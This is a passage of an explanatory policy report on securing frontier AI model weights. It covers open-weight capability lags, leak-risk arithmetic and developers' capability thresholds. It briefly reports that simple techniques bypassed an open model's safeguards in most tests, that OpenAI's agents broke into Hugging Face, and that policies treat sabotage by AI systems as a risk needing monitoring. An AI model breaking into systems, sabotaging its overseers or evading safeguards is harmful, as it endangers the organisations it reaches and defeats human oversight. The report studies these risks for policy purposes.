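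Neither body of evidence includes a case of someone stealing a model and running it recklessly. The agents in the July cases also did limited damage, so they support a forecast about careless use of stronger models but don't show that it would cause mass harm. The first people to steal a frontier model would probably be careful with it, because spies and professional gangs have reason to guard their copy. Reckless operators are more likely to appear later, after a gang or an insider has published the weights. Even then, anyone who wants to leave an agent running unsupervised can already download a free model, so the leaked one adds danger only to the extent that it is more capable.

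## When an equally capable model is already public

The argument's fourth premise is that the dangerous capability isn't already available elsewhere. This may stop being true a few months after a developer finishes training a model, because open-weight models keep improving, partly because their developers distill closed models.

### What one more copy adds

The marginal risk of a theft is the harm people would do if the stolen copy were in circulation, minus the harm they would do without it. The difference can be small even when both amounts are large. If a free model already helps novices make a virus, the world is in serious danger, but a second model with the same ability adds little to that danger.

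A developer has to make this comparison separately for each capability. A model might have a downloadable equal at breaking into computers but none at designing pathogens, so the premise would fail for cyberattack and hold for biology. Because both abilities are in the same file, the developer would still need to guard it to protect the biology capability. The comparison also has to cover ease of use. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open models are much cheaper to run than the closed ones they match, so an attacker might prefer a free model to a stolen one that is slightly better.

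OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company imitated a determined attacker who had the weights. It trained gpt-oss further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. The resulting model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold for biological risk. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but not substantially. OpenAI was deciding whether to publish a model, but a developer could use the same test to estimate how much a thief would gain from stolen weights.

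Some commentators think public models already match restricted ones at cyberattack. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that downloadable models had closed the gap, so it no longer mattered much whether Anthropic restricted Mythos. Whether he was right depends on how far those models were behind Mythos.

### Measuring the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and a downloadable model matching it. Researchers measure it by taking a downloadable model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first scored at least that high. Their estimates range from two to ten months, mostly because they use different tests and rules for what counts as a match.

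*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest overall figure for the gap between open and closed models, using an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, then grew daily because nobody published a better downloadable model. The 64-day figure is more relevant to theft because it measures how long that level of ability stayed out of public reach. It may be slightly too short, because Raschka looks for the first closed model that matched or beat Kimi, and Fable 5.1 may have been somewhat better.

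Epoch AI estimated how far open models lagged behind closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model on their own index, which combines many tests, and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag doesn't seem to be shrinking steadily.

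Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests. Their developers plausibly tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analysed 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests but eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The longer figures may be the better guide to danger, since an attacker's real task is more like a private test: nobody has published it for developers to tune their models to.

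Two measurements from 2026 estimate how far open models trail closed ones in cyberattack capability. In July, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models on specific hacking tasks and in simulated networks. According to The Decoder, it found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

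| Measurement | Subject | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Best open score on one index, traced back to the first closed model to reach it | 93 days, or 64 when the weights came out |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | Daily average on an index of many tests | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | 9 public and 8 private tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
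| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack | Specific tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattack | Cyber version of Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |

The lag also varies by task. On a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An overall score can hide differences like this, which matters because the nonproliferation argument depends on a few particular abilities.

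Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined one of those abilities directly. It found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a US government testing centre had also assessed GLM-5.3 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On this evidence, Uren was a couple of months early. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had a rare capability until about August. They might have kept some advantage after that, since two models can share an ability without being equally good at it.

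All these figures are measured from the date the public first gets access to a closed model, but a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends. If a developer tests a model privately for three months before offering it to customers, and an open model matches it four months after that, the thief's advantage could last seven months. The published lags are of little use for a model that the developer never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

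### Why biology has no figure

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the lag in months for biological weapons, the capability where such an estimate matters most to the argument. Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic's Fable 5 redirects requests about virology to a weaker model, so an outsider who tried to measure its skill would mostly be measuring the weaker model. Written tests are also a poor guide to laboratory work, as the bench trial with novices showed.

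General ability gives a rough indication of whether a public model is equally capable. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions and scores 147.3 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which became available to download in January 2026, scores 148.2, close enough to call a match. If its ability in biology kept pace with its general ability, anyone with suitable hardware has been able to get answers as good as o3's since then.

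A public model that matches a secured one in general ability might still be less capable in biology, because its developer can remove dangerous biological material from the training data. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biosecurity, describes an experiment called Deep Ignorance that tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. Models trained without the dangerous material did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats, but kept their general abilities. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, they stayed well below an unfiltered model. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

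However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. No defence in the experiment withstood an attacker who combined search with retraining. The models were also tiny by current standards. Filtering keeps the biology lag long only if every leading open developer does it, since a single capable unfiltered release would end the lag for everyone. The true biology lag could be about the same as the general lag or much longer.

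### What an early leak would cost

*When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, was written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Greenblatt guessed that public models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would raise the chance of a Covid-scale pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". He put Covid's death toll at about 30 million, so an increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, or 2,500 a month. His overall estimate was higher, perhaps 100,000 a year.

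Suppose a closed model has this ability, no public model does, and someone leaks the closed model's weights to the public two months after training ends. The leak causes extra deaths only until a downloadable model would have matched it anyway. If that would have happened twelve months after training ended, the leak adds ten months of danger, or 25,000 expected deaths. If it would have happened after four months, the leak adds two months of danger, or 5,000 expected deaths.

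| Lag from end of training | Extra months of public access | Expected deaths at 30,000 a year | Expected deaths at 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 25,000 | 83,000 |
| 6 months | 4 | 10,000 | 33,000 |
| 4 months | 2 | 5,000 | 17,000 |
| 3 months | 1 | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| 2 months or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic here is sound, but the inputs are uncertain. The timing of the leak is invented. The 0.1% is a guess, and Greenblatt says it depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, which nobody knows. It could be too high if a lack of practical skill holds novices back as much as the bench trial suggests, or too low if one attack inspires others, a possibility he also considers. A future pandemic could kill far more or far fewer people than Covid did. The lags are based on measurements of general ability and cyberattack capability,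 not biology.

The example also assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the year. Nobody would finish a weapon in the first week, and a group that needs a year for its project could not complete it within a two-month lead. The leak could still let that group start, and so finish, two months sooner. The table shows the harm from the danger arriving earlier.

These are the deaths expected if a leak happens. If the chance of such a leak is 1%, preventing it saves 250 expected lives with a twelve-month lag and 50 with a four-month lag. At the $1 million to $10 million per life that Greenblatt uses, which allows for wider economic damage, that is worth $250 million to $2.5 billion with the longer lag and $50 million to $500 million with the shorter one. The shorter lag therefore cuts the value of security by a factor of five in this example, but the remaining value would still justify substantial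 spending on security.

Greenblatt doesn't think people worried about AI should campaign against open releases at this level. He expects open weights to help outside researchers study how to keep later, far more powerful systems under control, and he thinks this benefit probably outweighs even "a large tax in blood". His reasoning doesn't apply to theft, because researchers get no benefit from a copy that a thief keeps secret, while some of the danger remains.

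### The case for adapting instead

If public models catch up within a year, security can only delay the spread of a capability. Several critics conclude that governments should put their effort into surviving the spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) called this adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm from a capability once a given number of people have it. In the earlier formula for dangerous capabilities, adaptation raises d, the share of damage that defenders prevent, while nonproliferation limits N, the number of holders. The paper proposed adaptation as a complement to limiting the spread.

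In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could help terrorists do catastrophic harm but rejects trying to keep it from them indefinitely. She argues that any fixed level of AI ability rapidly gets cheaper to reach, even as the frontier gets more expensive every year. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with a particular weapon, not the best one available. According to Toner, a task that requires a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years.

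She compares the problem to controlling nuclear weapons if bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Stopping an AI capability from spreading would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year. She would rather treat the period before it spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when governments can see what criminals will soon be able to do and use the time to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies fix their systems.

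Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. Enforcing it for longer would require governments to license models and restrict open releases, which would burden everyone who builds or uses AI to stop a few criminals. They also call nonproliferation brittle because, if society relies on it alone, the discovery of a much cheaper way to train models would defeat it all at once and leave society unprepared.

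Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and recover, and their main evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that bombard a program with unusual inputs until it breaks. These tools find flaws on a scale no human could match, yet defenders adopted them and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers brought down major websites for a period in the internet's early years, and that hospitals and schools are at real risk now.

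*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) argues that capable open models already exist and that people planning a crime won't respect limits on who may use them. For chemical and biological weapons, Rescorla would therefore rely mostly on physical controls such as DNA screening.

### Adaptation needs time

These critics object mainly to governments restricting what companies may publish. A developer that secures its own weights is doing something much milder, because it takes away nothing the public already had and mainly burdens its own staff. Toner supports limited nonproliferation that lengthens the buffer, and sees value in the current practice of keeping new frontier models private. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

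Their own proposals also depend on weight security to some extent. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the closed ones. If a thief publishes a model in the month its developer finishes it, defenders lose that time. Mythos is the best example so far of its value. Anthropic's partners had about four months before an open model could build similar exploits, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first two months. Rescorla notes that Mozilla, which found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos, is a poor guide to how others will fare because it had early access. Where attackers have equally good tools, he expects them to find many of the same flaws before defenders can distribute the fixes.

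An experiment with Firefox shows what happens once the buffer has run out. When Mozilla repairs a flaw, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this code and about $1,000 worth of computing. The model identified the original flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. A user who merely loaded a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords. Once such a model is public, software companies have to write updates faster and change how they distribute them.

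Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind, because Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can deploy a new model during an emergency, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

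By late October 2026, even some supporters of open models were less sure that defenders would keep up. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities dubbed "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

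A harder problem for both sides is that the buffer may be too short for the adaptation that matters most. Public models are roughly two to ten months behind on the published measurements. The first Covid vaccines took about a year, and laws that would make DNA screening compulsory have taken far longer. Weight security can't lengthen the buffer. It only prevents a theft from ending it early, and another developer can still publish an equal model on schedule. To lengthen it, governments would have to slow open releases of dangerous models, which Toner and the others mostly want to avoid.

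Delaying access has some value even if nobody uses the time to improve defences. In the worked example, all 25,000 deaths come from the ten months of earlier access, and the figure leaves out any benefit from better defences afterwards. If governments used those ten months to cut the later danger by a tenth, they would save another 3,000 expected lives in every following year. Greenblatt thinks good DNA screening could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. If so, using the delay to improve defences would matter more than the delay itself.

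### When every developer points to the others

Marginal risk is a sound way to compare models, but using it to assign responsibility can excuse an entire industry. Suppose five companies have each published an equally dangerous model. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing because the other four would remain, even though together they caused all of the danger. This can happen because developers have no common standard. As *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes, one company can freely publish, after minimal testing, a model that another thinks too dangerous to publish.

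Pointing to rivals is a much weaker excuse for lax security than for publication. If five developers guard equally dangerous models and each has a 1% chance of a public leak this year, the chance of at least one leak is 4.9%. A developer that eliminates its own risk reduces this to 3.9%, so its effort helps nearly as much as it would if it were the only developer. The benefit becomes small only when leaks from the others are very likely. If each of the four had a 50% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one would already be about 94%, and the fifth developer's 1% would add only about 0.06 percentage points. A company that wants to relax its security because of its rivals should therefore have to show that their weights are likely to leak, not just assert that they are careless.

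Anthropic now allows itself some reasoning of this kind. Before 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that approach, arguing that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The current policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but says it can't promise to do alone. The second group includes its recommendation of roughly SL4 security for models that could help create new biological weapons.

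The policy imposes requirements when Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors. Anthropic then has to explain in its risk report how its models and protections compare with theirs and how much the comparison influenced the decision. It also has to describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The company also has to acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from others.

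These rules make it harder to use the excuse quietly, but they set no limit on marginal risk and don't forbid the company to proceed. An appendix adds firmer commitments for Anthropic's most capable future models, those able to automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly the only company with such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If every competitor has strong protections, Anthropic will match them or wait. Neither commitment covers the case where some rivals are careful and one is not, which is when a company would be most tempted to use its rivals as an excuse.

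Anthropic's definition compares its own risk with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so much depends on what counts as unavoidable. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the risk from it is unavoidable in this sense. A rival's poorly guarded weights don't pose an unavoidable risk, because the rival or a government could still have them guarded properly.

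## Capability thresholds as the trigger for stronger security

A developer that wants to guard dangerous models has to decide when a model has become dangerous, preferably before anyone tries to steal it. The usual method is to set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability at which the developer promises stronger protection. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of safety policies based on such thresholds in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025.

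### From a threat to a level of security

To set a threshold, a developer chooses a threat and works out what currently prevents it. The developer then describes the ability that would remove that obstacle, designs tests for that ability, and decides in advance how strongly to protect the weights of a model that has it.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, addressed the risk that AI would give amateurs the expertise they lacked to acquire and use weapons of mass destruction. A model reached the policy's CBRN-3 threshold, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic then had to apply two ASL-3 standards to the model, one for safeguards on its use and one for protecting its weights. Anthropic explained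 that the ability could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. In the earlier formula, N would rise and d would not rise enough to offset it.

The tests had to account for possible theft, so Anthropic tested versions without safety training and tried to match the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker could use. Full tests were due again when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or when six months of other improvements had built up. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better methods.

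Anthropic took on the burden of showing that a model was well short of the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Tests for rare and dangerous skills often give unclear results, so this rule can easily determine whether a model gets stronger security. When the evidence is unclear, the company pays for more security instead of leaving the public to bear the risk.

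Under the policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, Anthropic could temporarily keep the weights on an isolated network. If it had no adequate temporary measure, it would delete the weights, which few companies have promised to do with their main product. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

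### The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, needed only ASL-2 security, designed to stop most opportunistic thieves. But it did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks used as proxies for making biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to have ASL-3 protections ready for its next leading model, whether or not test results required them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections in place before it needed them and wanted to start finding their faults early.

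The next leading model, Claude Opus 4, clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several of the stand-in tasks, including some about acquiring a virus. Some of the outside experts who tested it found it different in kind from any model they had seen. Anthropic was still testing Opus 4 at launch and had not established that it had crossed the threshold, but applied ASL-3 because it couldn't rule that out. It said it might return the model to ASL-2 if later results allowed. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved less, so it stayed at ASL-2.

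| ASL-3 security covers | ASL-3 security excludes |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks |
| State-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and employees working for a state |

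Anthropic left the strongest outside attackers out of the ASL-3 security standard because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That reasoning holds if only the thief uses the model, but a copy stolen by a state could still leak to the beginners the standard is concerned with. ASL-3 is therefore strong enough only if states rarely lose or share what they steal.

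Anthropic excluded employees from the attackers ASL-3 must protect against, mainly because it thought jailbreaks were a more likely route to mass misuse. The exclusion took effect eight days before Opus 4's launch and covers the people best placed to copy the weights. RAND's third class of attacker includes an insider with real access, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for the new standard. Anyone who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. These requirements hinder even the insiders whom the standard excludes from its scope. Another control prevents unapproved software from running on staff computers.

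The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It helps because the file is large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic described its first version of this control as preliminary, and hoped to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% it had expected the standard to require.

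### The four rows of Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Each of the four rows in its main table pairs a capability with what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for every frontier developer.

| Capability | Who must not gain from it | Anthropic's own plan | Weight security recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
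| Replacing the rare experts needed to create new ones | Well-funded teams with trained scientists | At least ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions | The AI system itself | Publish its abilities, its tendencies and the monitoring | None stated |
| Automating AI research | Anyone, including leading states and the developer's own staff | Research into new security methods, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4 |

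Anthropic's example of a precaution for known weapons is central control over outside applications and software updates. This advice to others is weaker than the ASL-3 level in Anthropic's own plan, which covers organised crime. The advice would do little against a gang that stole the weights to sell them to amateurs, so Anthropic's own plan is better suited to that danger.

For new weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. Before the rewording in May, Anthropic required only that a model give significant help, but the potential damage had to be far beyond that of Covid-19. Damage comparable to Covid-19 is now enough.

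The recommended level rises to SL4 at this threshold because the likely thief is now a state weapons programme. But Anthropic's plan requires only protections as strong as ASL-3, which are not designed to stop states that target the company. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed the threshold, it could therefore keep its promise without security designed to stop the most likely thief.

The row on sabotage concerns an AI system that its developer or a government relies on heavily, and that could misuse its position to make a later catastrophe more likely. The remedies are monitoring, restricted access and code review. Such misuse can happen without any theft, so the row has little to do with nonproliferation.

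Automated research could lead to all the other dangerous capabilities, though it isn't a weapon itself. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing such a model would not make even a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that their own staff, up to the chief executive, could not misuse it. A thief would need enormous computing power to turn the model into a better one, so the main concern is states and large companies rather than small extremist groups.

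Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits it has been difficult to apply. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold if it merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

### From lists of controls to arguments about attackers

Earlier versions of the policy attached a specific list of controls to each level. Anthropic found these lists too rigid, so it loosened them in October 2024 and stopped using them for future levels in 2026. A developer should instead name the attackers who matter and make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make any of them significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the ASL labels for the protections it already has.

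A security requirement that names the attackers a developer must stop suits nonproliferation better than a list of security measures. A company can complete every item on a list and still leave an easy way in, and attackers' methods change faster than a published policy. Naming the attackers keeps the focus on who would end up with the model. It also lets the requirement change with political conditions. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, so an effective international agreement could reduce the security each needs.

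It is easier to check whether a company has installed a control than to agree on whether its argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and would like outside bodies to decide. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. Its policy requires outside review only when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

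Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite turned its most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed the rules about deleting weights and pausing training when security is lacking. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in particular competitive situations, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

The earlier promise, in Anthropic's 2025 policy, was firmer but partly empty. The policy would have required ASL-4 for the most dangerous models, but Anthropic had not yet written down what ASL-4 involved. SL4 does have a published description, although it is unclear whether any developer has reached it.

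### OpenAI's thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also work during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Critical rule suits the danger of theft better, because a model can be stolen before release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

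In biology, a model is High if its help enables novices to create known threats, and Critical if its help enables experts to create highly dangerous new ones. Anthropic makes much the same division. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it removes the main obstacles to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

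OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time in 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that its coming model Astra had reached Critical in cyberattack, and paused some of the work. None of its earlier models had exceeded High. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) adds that OpenAI increased its testing of safeguards and security controls. OpenAI compared this to June 2025, when it had added security controls as its models approached the High level in biology.

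On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to Astra and to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different unreleased model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later.

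The threshold led OpenAI to slow a valuable model because of a doubt. But resolving that doubt took more than three weeks, and Astra's weights existed throughout. The company was also rewriting its rules just as a model first tested the strictest of them.

### Google's thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a policy developed by Google DeepMind, links each threshold directly to RAND's scale and gives a reason for each choice. Google calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

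For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes this as one of the update's two main changes and a higher standard than before. Google accepts that a leak could do great damage because defences are hard to build. It doesn't recommend SL3, because the people who would gain most from the model probably couldn't steal it. As with ASL-3, this assumes that the person who steals the model is the one who uses it.

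Google expects well-resourced states to want a model capable of cyberattack, but still recommends only security level 2+ for it, because automated defence and changes in society could limit the damage and higher security would slow innovation. This argument is reasonable for ordinary software flaws, which defenders can fix, but much less convincing for weaknesses in encryption like those disclosed in December 2026. Google also recommends 2+ for models that are very good at manipulating people, since it expects such harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond.

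Google reserves the higher security levels for AI research capabilities. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. It considers SL4 justified, even though it would considerably hinder innovation, because someone who stole such a model could soon build far more dangerous ones.

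| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | ASL-3 | High | SL2+ |
| New biological weapons | ASL-3 as its own plan, SL4 as advice to the industry | Critical | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High and Critical | SL2+ |
| Automated AI research | Security research as its own plan, SL4 as advice to the industry | High and Critical | SL3 or SL4 |
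| If the security is missing | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations | Development halts at Critical | Google may judge a lower level adequate |

The companies disagree most about cyberattacks. Anthropic's table has no row for them, even though the company restricts Mythos 5 because of its hacking skill. OpenAI treats the same kind of skill as a reason to stop development. All three would presumably protect such a model, but only OpenAI and Google have announced in advance what would trigger that protection.

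Google also gives itself the most discretion if its security falls short. It may accept a lower level if that level matches what others apply to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It may also lower the recommendation if public models with weaker security can already do the same things. The allowance for public models applies the marginal risk premise. Matching other developers' security is harder to defend, because their models may still be secret, and a second poorly guarded model gives thieves another chance to steal similar capabilities.

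### How firmly companies link danger to security

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each policy on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A policy that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have raised their scores considerably by copying one another.

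One criterion was how clearly a company stated the security required at each level of danger. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, and Google and Meta scored 75%. OpenAI scored 10% because it described security measures for models with High capability without stating what standard they had to meet, and gave no such detail for Critical ones. Amazon did best at describing the measures themselves, including its encryption standards, while xAI and Naver scored zero.

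A company can clearly link a capability threshold to a security level and still choose the wrong level. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had shown in advance that its chosen security would keep the remaining risk within a stated limit. To do that, a company would first have to state how much risk it accepts, and none had expressed this as a probability of a given amount of harm. OpenAI came fairly close by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say how likely such an event could be before it would act. Without that figure, nobody can calculate whether a threshold requires SL2 or SL4.

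Companies can also remove a threshold that has become inconvenient. A draft of xAI's policy set specific limits for cyberattack capabilities. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored above those limits, and the final policy of August 2025 left them out.

The scores measure whether a policy contains a promise, not whether the promise is wise or the company keeps it. SaferAI had also helped write G42's policy, which scored highest for clear security levels. The evaluation used Anthropic's 2025 policy. The current version would probably gain marks for naming SL4 but lose some for making it a recommendation, since the team scored firm commitments above discretionary ones.

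### What the law requires

Companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but laws in Europe and the United States now depend on them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations does so. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria.

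The code requires a developer to set a security goal that specifies the attackers it intends to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. These attackers must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code doesn't specify a RAND level, but of the laws and codes described here, it comes closest to making security depend on capability.

It also contains an exemption based on marginal risk. The duty to secure a model doesn't apply if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. In early December 2026, the best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best closed ones, so the exemption could cover many older closed models. But "inferior" is hard to define. If models were compared by an overall score, the exemption could cover a model that was worse than a public one at most things but better at designing pathogens.

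California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they test for catastrophic risk and protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. The state doesn't set the level of protection, but it can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

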